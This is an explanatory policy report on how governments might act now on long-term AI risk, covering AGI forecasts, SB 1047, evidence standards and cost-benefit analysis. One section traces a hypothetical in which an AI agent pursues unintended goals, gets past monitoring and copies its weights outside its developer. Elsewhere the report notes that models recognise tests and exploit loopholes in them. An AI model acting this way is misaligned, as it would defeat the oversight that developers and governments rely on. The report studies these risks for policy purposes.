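# Translating long-term AI risk concerns into near-term policy actions

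## What does acting today on a long-term AI risk involve?

Governments have to decide what, if anything, to do now about harms from artificial intelligence that have not happened and may never happen. A *long-term AI risk* is a possible severe harm from AI systems more capable, or more widely used, than today's, such as people losing control of them. Despite the name, some forecasters think such systems could arrive next year. A *near-term action* is a law, budget, institution, standard or plan that a government can adopt within about two years. Choosing an action requires working out how the harm could happen, what a government would need at that point, how long that would take to build, and therefore what has to start now.

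### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The vocabulary grew out of a dispute among researchers. In the mid-2010s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warnings from Bill Gates and Elon Musk drew public attention to the idea of AI far beyond human ability. Many people in the field objected that such AI was not close and that existing systems already caused problems. Baum (2016), a researcher on catastrophic risks, quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft calling such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018) named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*.

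By 2019, "near-term" AI concerns meant issues such as privacy and biased algorithms, and "long-term" concerns meant superhuman AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that treating the two as disconnected was a mistake. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could change how the long-term ones turn out, and people working on today's problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term.

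In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that writers were using "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their impacts lie, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and they need not go together. An algorithm in use today, for example, could entrench an inequality for generations. Confusing the four also leads to mistaken arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

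Distance in time and uncertainty are separate matters. Pensions for people now aged 30 fall due decades from now, but actuaries can estimate their total cost fairly well. An earthquake under a city could come tomorrow or in two hundred years. Long-term AI risk is more like the earthquake in that its timing is uncertain, but there is no record of earlier cases on which to base an estimate.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the research organisation RAND, used the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Casino gambling is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone accepts the odds. With advanced AI, all three questions are open. Researchers disagree about whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement, how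 likely disaster is, and how much present benefit to give up to make it less likely. More data has not settled these disagreements. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### What AI can do now, and when people expect AGI

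Much of the argument about timing concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Today's systems fall short of that, by much more on some tasks than on others. The leading ones work as *agents*. A person sets a goal, and the program works for hours at a time, planning the steps, writing and running code, and correcting its mistakes.

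METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures this ability by "time horizon", the length of task, as timed on human professionals, that a model completes successfully half the time. According to Sarma and colleagues, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth then sped up. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model's time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A model released in February already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart.

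In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are improving fast in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but do weaker work on tasks that take judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

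Expected dates for AGI have moved closer, but how close they are depends heavily on who is asked and what the question is. The older forecasts in the table below come from a review by Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND staff directed and checked it. The newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May, and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*.

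| Forecast made | Forecasters | Event | Central estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own fairly easy test | about 2070 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | Users of Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own fairly easy test | about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| 2022 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | Sarma and colleagues |
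| 2023 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | even odds before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
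| November 2026 | *AI 2027* group | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

Only rows about the same event can be compared. In 2023 the same survey produced dates 69 years apart for "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people) and "full automation of labour", which sound alike to most readers. The panel's 2050 and the survey's 2047 come from different groups answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show that experts now expect AGI later. The panel's question left out physical work and let the AI cost up to five times as much as people. Its 2050 figure also assumes that AGI will be recognised before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of being recognised is later, somewhere between 2050 and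 2065.

The sharpest recent change in forecast dates rests on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. Lifland and colleagues changed their dates mainly because METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

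Other evidence supports both sides. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, including the forecasters with the best record on world events. Both can be right, because test scores have risen faster than most people predicted while useful work has lagged behind those scores. A government therefore cannot safely dismiss the early dates as hype or rely on them as a schedule.

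Planners can prepare for a long-term AI risk before they agree on how likely it is. A *forecast* states what will happen or how likely it is. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans without claiming that it is likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts more like the scenarios in defence ministries, where planners prepare a response to a war over Taiwan while still disagreeing about its odds.

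### From an escaped agent back to a present measure

Suppose the concern is that AI agents escape human control. The feared harm is that an agent, or thousands of copies of it, would run on computers its developer cannot reach, break into other systems and do damage that nobody can quickly stop. People can already disagree about whether this would be a catastrophe or something more like a bad computer virus.

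One way an AI agent could escape its developers' control starts inside an AI company. Staff give agents broad access to code, machines and passwords so that the agents can do research unattended. An agent then pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or pursues the intended goal by means they would forbid. It gets past the monitoring, then copies its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, to outside machines and keeps running there. All four steps have to happen, so strong doubt about any one of them is enough to doubt the whole path. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had occurred, the whole path would have a probability of about 6%.

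The evidence is better for the early steps than for the last. AI already does part of the research at Anthropic, if METR's estimate is right, and METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is harder to judge whether an agent could sustain itself outside for weeks, and Naam's figures on real work are a reason to doubt it. Researchers who agree about the danger may still disagree about the remedy. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the group disagreed about timelines and how to govern it.

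The pathway matters for policy because all of it happens before any product launch. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. With electricity, factory productivity rose two to four decades after adoption. A labour ministry can wait for effects to show up in its statistics, but a security ministry that monitored only released products would learn of an escape too late.

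If the company discovers the escape on a Friday evening, the government can help only if the company has a duty to report it and an office to call. The office needs people who can read the agent's logs and judge whether copies are still running. Someone needs legal power to make the company suspend the model and to make cloud providers disconnect the machines it is using. Some of those machines will be abroad, so officials need counterparts there who will answer their calls. A critic could argue that the company and existing cybersecurity teams would manage better without the government, or that a power to switch off computers is itself dangerous.

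Most of what a government would need in an AI emergency takes longer to build than the emergency would last. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Britain moved faster, with strong backing from its prime minister. It announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, and the institute that grew out of it published its first test results in May 2024. Even a study can take months. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) recommends that the EU commission a report on preparing for AGI, to be completed within six months. Parliaments can pass emergency laws in days, so legislation may not need as long as these examples suggest, but staff still need to have worked together on advanced AI systems beforehand.

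The last step is to work out when to start. If the capacity takes *L* years to build and the need arises at time *T*, work has to start by *T* − *L*. Nobody knows *T*, so planners have to estimate how likely the need is to arise before the work is finished. For example, if a reporting law and a trained response team together need three years, work begun in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that is too late, and the government should also look for quicker substitutes, such as a voluntary reporting agreement, experts on loan, or a rehearsal next spring. On the expert panel's figures, the chance of AGI by 2039 is only about one in five, and a delay of a few years would do little harm. But judging delay by the chance of AGI understates its risk, because an agent may not have to be an AGI to escape. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities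 can come before AGI on any definition.

The subtraction also helps show which measures to start first. Recruiting testers, drafting the reporting duty and naming a responsible official take a long time to produce results but cost little to begin, so starting them now is justified even if *T* is quite uncertain. Powers that an official could draft in a week can wait. Expensive measures, such as new controls built into data centres, need a stronger case that the risk pathway itself is real.

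How long a policy measure stays useful depends on what it covers. A rule specifying how to monitor one type of model could be obsolete in two years, whereas a duty to report an escaped agent would apply however its developer had built it. Some object that AI, or the law around it, will change so much before a long-term risk arises that today's work will be useless. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) considers this objection overstated, since policy may keep its value longer than people assume.

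## How much evidence should governments have before they act?

If work has to start years before it is needed, governments must begin before anyone can prove the need will arise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society comes in slowly. Governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures that can be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

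David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a wider version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the *Collingridge dilemma*. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

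Some measures also stop working if governments act too late. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of closing borders in a pandemic, which helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Restrictions on releasing an AI model's weights for anyone to download must similarly come before the release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. Many other measures, such as labelling AI-generated images, can still work if a government introduces them a year late. Deciding whether to act early or wait for more evidence is therefore hardest when waiting would permanently rule out an option.

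Waiting also does not always bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity risks, but for risks from future capabilities, researchers still rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Testing has also become harder because AI models now more often recognise when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so regulators can learn less from a good result than they once could.

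### SB 1047 and the demand for proof

The argument over how much evidence is enough intensified in California in 2024 over the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047. The bill covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some models that developers made by training those further. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

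Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted version. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a summary in a database of AI laws, gives the deadline as 72 hours. These incidents included the escape of a model's weights, so the bill would have given California the reporting duty needed for an escaped agent. The bill would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable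 risk" of critical harm, or using it for much beyond training and testing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any such law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but did not define the phrase. As a better approach, he cited more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

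Five days before the veto of SB 1047, 17 academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", because a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They asked for research on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If a chatbot only repeats what any library holds, restricting it burdens its users without protecting anyone. SB 1047 partly applied this test, since its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

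The words "highly committal" matter, because the same paper looked favourably on transparency requirements, incident reporting and perhaps a public registry of capable models.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who also signed that paper, and Sayash Kapoor object to using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction as evidence for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that a legitimate state must explain to people why it restricts their freedom, and they argue that a forecaster's hunch is not an adequate explanation. An insurer can base a probability on past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory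 of AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. The organisers paid participants for persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

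Forecasters' past accuracy cannot show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high. Because they differ only on very rare events, their accuracy scores are almost the same. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

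This is a strong argument against basing a law on any such figure, whether 10% or 0.01%, so it does not justify ignoring the risk. Governments can also get test results on the earlier steps towards a disaster, such as whether an agent can get past its developer's monitoring.

### Is the available evidence biased?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policy needs evidence, but argues that the evidence governments have is skewed, so a government that acts only on that evidence will keep missing the same kinds of risk.

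One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment show that disclosure is still a problem.

Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can fairly easily count a model's openly offensive statements and train it to stop making them. Subtle bias in how a model describes different groups of people is harder to detect, and models that no longer make openly offensive statements still show it. Harm to a whole society is even harder to study in a laboratory.

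Governments also have to decide how much weight to give the absence of past disasters. Casper and colleagues say that the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986 helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Those missions were real evidence of safety, but they should not have outweighed specific warnings about seals that stiffened in the cold. The equivalent question for AI is whether anyone has a warning that specific.

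Casper and colleagues also point out that much of the research comes from technology companies or from academics who have taken their money. Five of the September 2024 paper's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list, although it later added a general note that some affiliations were missing. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Selection can also bias the research in the other direction, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, who come from both camps, all belonged to the writing group of the 2026 safety report.

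### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Casper and colleagues accuse industries of using demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these lines beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from members of Congress and invite readers to guess the source of each, which isn't easy.

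The similar wording shows that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but the cases differ. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US surgeon general had said so publicly the year before. The tobacco companies were disputing the cause of deaths that had already happened. Nobody has died because an AI system escaped human control, so a sceptic who asks for evidence of that danger may be asking sincerely.

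The industry is also divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, whereas tobacco executives spent decades denying that their product was dangerous.

Warnings about tobacco and climate change proved right, but a warning about saccharin did not. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. The diet-food industry fought the ban, and Congress postponed it to allow more study. Researchers later found that saccharin causes cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in people. At the time, the industry's demand for more research would have sounded much like the tobacco companies'.

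Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies might capture the evidence by swamping regulators with technical material. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses offered less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of capture, but their method cannot detect private lobbying, research funding or data that a company keeps to itself. The comparison with tobacco is strongest on that last point, because AI companies, like cigarette makers before them, know things about their products that outsiders can't check.

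### Rules that limit and rules that inform

If companies hold the missing evidence, a government can require them to produce it. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. When officials understand a risk poorly, they have a reason to delay a ban, which might restrict the wrong thing, but also a reason to adopt a reporting rule, which would help them understand the risk. Courts similarly require less evidence to authorise a search than to convict.

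By this test, SB 1047 was mostly a process law. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that the bill mainly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, and evidence mattered most for that provision.

The distinction also answers part of Newsom's complaint about size. A cost threshold is a crude basis for a ban, but Casper and colleagues reply that when it only triggers a duty to register models, the worst result is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Newsom's other point still holds, though, because a registry of expensive models would miss a dangerous cheap one.

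A rule can meet the definition of process regulation and still be costly and uninformative. An obligation to guard model weights against foreign spies governs how a developer works, but it could require expensive security and would give the government little information. Most of the 15 objectives that Casper and colleagues propose avoid this by requiring only documents. For instance, a company would have to describe its security but not meet a set standard. Casper and colleagues do not quantify the costs, which would vary considerably between measures.

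| Objective | What it would reveal | Likely costs |
|---|---|---|
| Register advanced models, including unreleased ones | Which powerful models exist inside companies | A little paperwork; officials must keep commercial secrets safe |
| Document computing resources | Who has the capacity to build the most advanced models, and where | Cheap to compile; useful to rivals if it leaks |
| Commission independent risk assessments | Whether a company's own safety tests hold up | Fees, staff time, outsiders' access to secrets, perhaps a later release |
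| Document shutdown procedures | Whether a company has a plan for stopping its models | Small, unless the company then has to build the means |
| Report serious incidents | Failures that a company might otherwise keep quiet | Investigations and legal exposure; trivial reports may swamp officials |
| Protect whistleblowers | Dangers that managers have hidden | Employment disputes and some leaks of confidential material |

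These measures work better together. A report of an escaped model is much less useful to officials who did not know the model existed.

### What seven jurisdictions require

Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 objectives in February 2025. The table counts how many objectives each one met.

| Jurisdiction | Met in full | Met in part | Proposed only | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
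| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only objective that the United States, Canada and Britain met was having a government institute to study AI risks. No jurisdiction had given courts the power to compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. The counts weight all 15 objectives equally, and a law that meets an objective may still go unenforced.

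Some of the laws have since begun to take effect. South Korea's AI act came into force in January 2026. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's commentary on the safety report. The US institute still operates, now as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management as voluntary, although 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025.

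California returned to the subject in a report that Newsom ordered. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, had also led the 2024 call for a high standard of proof. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favoured transparency and whistleblower protection, as Johnson reported in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* (2025). Casper and colleagues had asked for the same things a few months earlier. The state then passed a transparency law. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, the law left companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, set no standard for them to meet, and allowed 15 days to report an incident.

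### The costs of asking, and what happens to the answers

One objection to Casper and colleagues' list is that it would burden developers. They answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts. That is a fair answer for those three companies, but a smaller developer may have no compliance staff, which is a reason to keep a high cost threshold like SB 1047's. Another objection is that reporting rules lead to bans. They answer that this would happen only if lawmakers found the reported information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work.

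Companies that must report every danger they find may stop looking for them. Lawyers already advise firms to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because the documents can turn up in court. Casper and colleagues would therefore make risk assessments compulsory as well. But then someone in government has to judge whether an assessment was thorough, which takes expertise that many governments are still building.

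Governments can also receive good evidence and do little with it. The surgeon general's report on smoking came out in 1964, but Congress did not give the FDA power to regulate tobacco until 2009. In research that Tran and colleagues cite, Love examined 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency can formally acknowledge information without acting on it. Many of those comments may not have deserved a change, however, so the figure doesn't measure how much good evidence agencies ignored.

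One remedy is for governments to decide in advance how they would respond to particular findings. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a model demonstrating a particular dangerous capability, to policy responses. People could then agree on a response while disagreeing about whether the government would ever need it. Casper and colleagues found the proposal too vague to use and worried that others could exploit such plans to stall.

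People who disagree about the danger can still support reporting rules, since each side can expect the results to support its view. They don't share a similar reason to support limits on what companies may build or release. How much evidence governments need before imposing such a limit depends on what would be lost if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and on how much harm the limit would prevent if the danger were real.

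## Can a cost-benefit test justify acting now?

Governments usually use *cost-benefit analysis* to compare the cost of a measure with the harm it would prevent, both valued in money. Analysts multiply each possible harm by its probability, estimate how much of this expected harm the measure would prevent, and favour the measure if that amount exceeds its cost. For a long-term risk, they have to compare an immediate cost with a benefit that may arrive decades later, if at all.

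### Present value and the New Orleans floods

Analysts make that comparison by *discounting*, which converts future sums into *present value*. If $100 invested today grows to $107 in a year, then a promise of $107 next year is worth $100 now, and the *discount rate* is 7%. At that rate, preventing $1 billion of damage 50 years from now is worth about $34 million today, compared with about $228 million at 3%.

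*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of the New Orleans Flood Protection System* (Hallegatte, 2006) examined whether New Orleans should build defences against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank paper, repeated the analysis with slightly different figures. The defences would cost $20 billion. A category 5 hurricane has about a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the city in any year and would do $25 billion of damage, including $5 billion for lives lost, so the expected damage is $50 million a year. Over the life of the defences, the paper estimates the benefit at $1.3 billion with a 7% discount rate and $6 billion with a 3% rate, both far below the cost.

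Those totals depend on an assumption missing from the first formula that the World Bank paper prints. If the damage from a flood stayed at $25 billion, the benefit would be at most about $0.76 billion at 7% and $1.7 billion at 3%. The published totals fit only if the damage grows by about 3% a year along with the economy. Hallegatte's original formula includes this growth:

*B* = Σ *p* × *d* × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))ⁿ

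Here *B* is the benefit, *p* the annual probability of the flood, *d* the damage it would do today, *g* the growth in damage and *r* the discount rate, and the sum runs over every year *n* that the defences last. When *g* and *r* are both 3% they cancel, so each year adds the full $50 million and the total reaches $6 billion after about 120 years. The paper's net loss of $18.3 billion at 7% also looks like a slip, since $1.3 billion minus $20 billion is a loss of $18.7 billion.

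Kalra and colleagues then changed the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Benefit at 7% | Benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $1.3 billion | $6 billion |
| Such floods become five times as likely over the century | $2.4 billion | $23 billion |
| Each flood also does more damage to the wider economy | $4.8 billion | $46 billion |
| Side effects halve the lowest estimate or double the highest | $0.6 billion | $92 billion |

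The third row triples the insurers' $20 billion estimate of direct losses to $60 billion, though the benefits in the paper only double. The highest result is still about 150 times the lowest. At 7%, none of these changes makes the defences worth $20 billion. At 3%, the defences pay for themselves once the analysis allows for more frequent floods.

Hallegatte explains that 7% represents what the money could earn if invested elsewhere, while 3% reflects how ordinary savers trade spending now against spending later, so neither rate is simply correct. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the Biden administration replaced both rates with a single rate of 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration has since brought the older ones back.

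The choice of discount rate matters less for AI if the harm would come soon. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% cuts the value of a benefit ten years away by about a third, but one a century away by about 98%. For a danger that might arrive in the 2030s, the result depends much more on how likely the harm is and how far a measure would reduce it.

### What would it be worth spending on AI?

Suppose an emergency team for escaped AI agents costs $1 billion over ten years, and an escape would do $100 billion of damage. Leaving discounting aside, the team pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that damage by one percentage point.

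When the harm is death, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use figures of about that size.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He first calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US economic output (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year, the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about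 0.3%, though he doubts that anyone would call that amount optimal.

Jones then built a model to estimate how much to spend when money can remove only part of the risk. His main case assumes:

- a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it
- that spending can remove at most half of this risk
- that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part
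- a value of $10 million per life, with no weight on future generations.

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, optimal spending falls to 8.3%. If Jones also counts one future generation, it rises to 29.5%. He then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%.

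These percentages look much too high for the inputs, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of what it costs. Jones's equations appear to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up. If both calculations used ten years, the main-case inputs would justify no spending at all, and the averages from the random runs would fall too. The simple $100,000 calculation still holds, but a large budget would be justified only if the measures it funded reduced risk more per dollar than Jones assumes.

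*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, starts from particular measures and argues that saving the lives of people already alive is enough to justify them. Many other arguments for preventing extinction count the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot rely on those arguments, because many voters reject the premise and because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

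The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the next century carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of an event that kills at least five billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

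Shulman and Thornley propose a package of US measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five people in nine by 0.1 percentage points. That would save an average of 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the test even if only they are counted.

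At most $10 billion of this money would go to AI safety and governance, while about $300 billion would go to measures against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new diseases. With the same values, the AI work would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

### Where the numbers come from

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of extinction applies to both calculations, because Jones's 1% and Ord's 10% are not based on any record of similar events. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, since the risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify acting.

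That reply works well for a small budget. Even the 0.38% risk by 2100 that forecasters with strong records gave in the extinction tournament comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly. A $10 billion programme would break even by removing roughly 3% of that. The reply works much less well for a budget of several per cent of GDP. Even Jones's method gives a budget of zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

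Extreme outcomes can also dominate the calculation. At $7 million a life, the death of every American would be a loss of about $2,300 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that adds $230 billion to the expected harm, while a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 billion cyberattack adds only $10 billion. Most of the total comes from the probability that people know least about. Kalra and colleagues cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that if the probability of climate damage falls slowly enough as the damage gets larger, a cost-benefit analysis implies that all greenhouse gas emissions should stop immediately.

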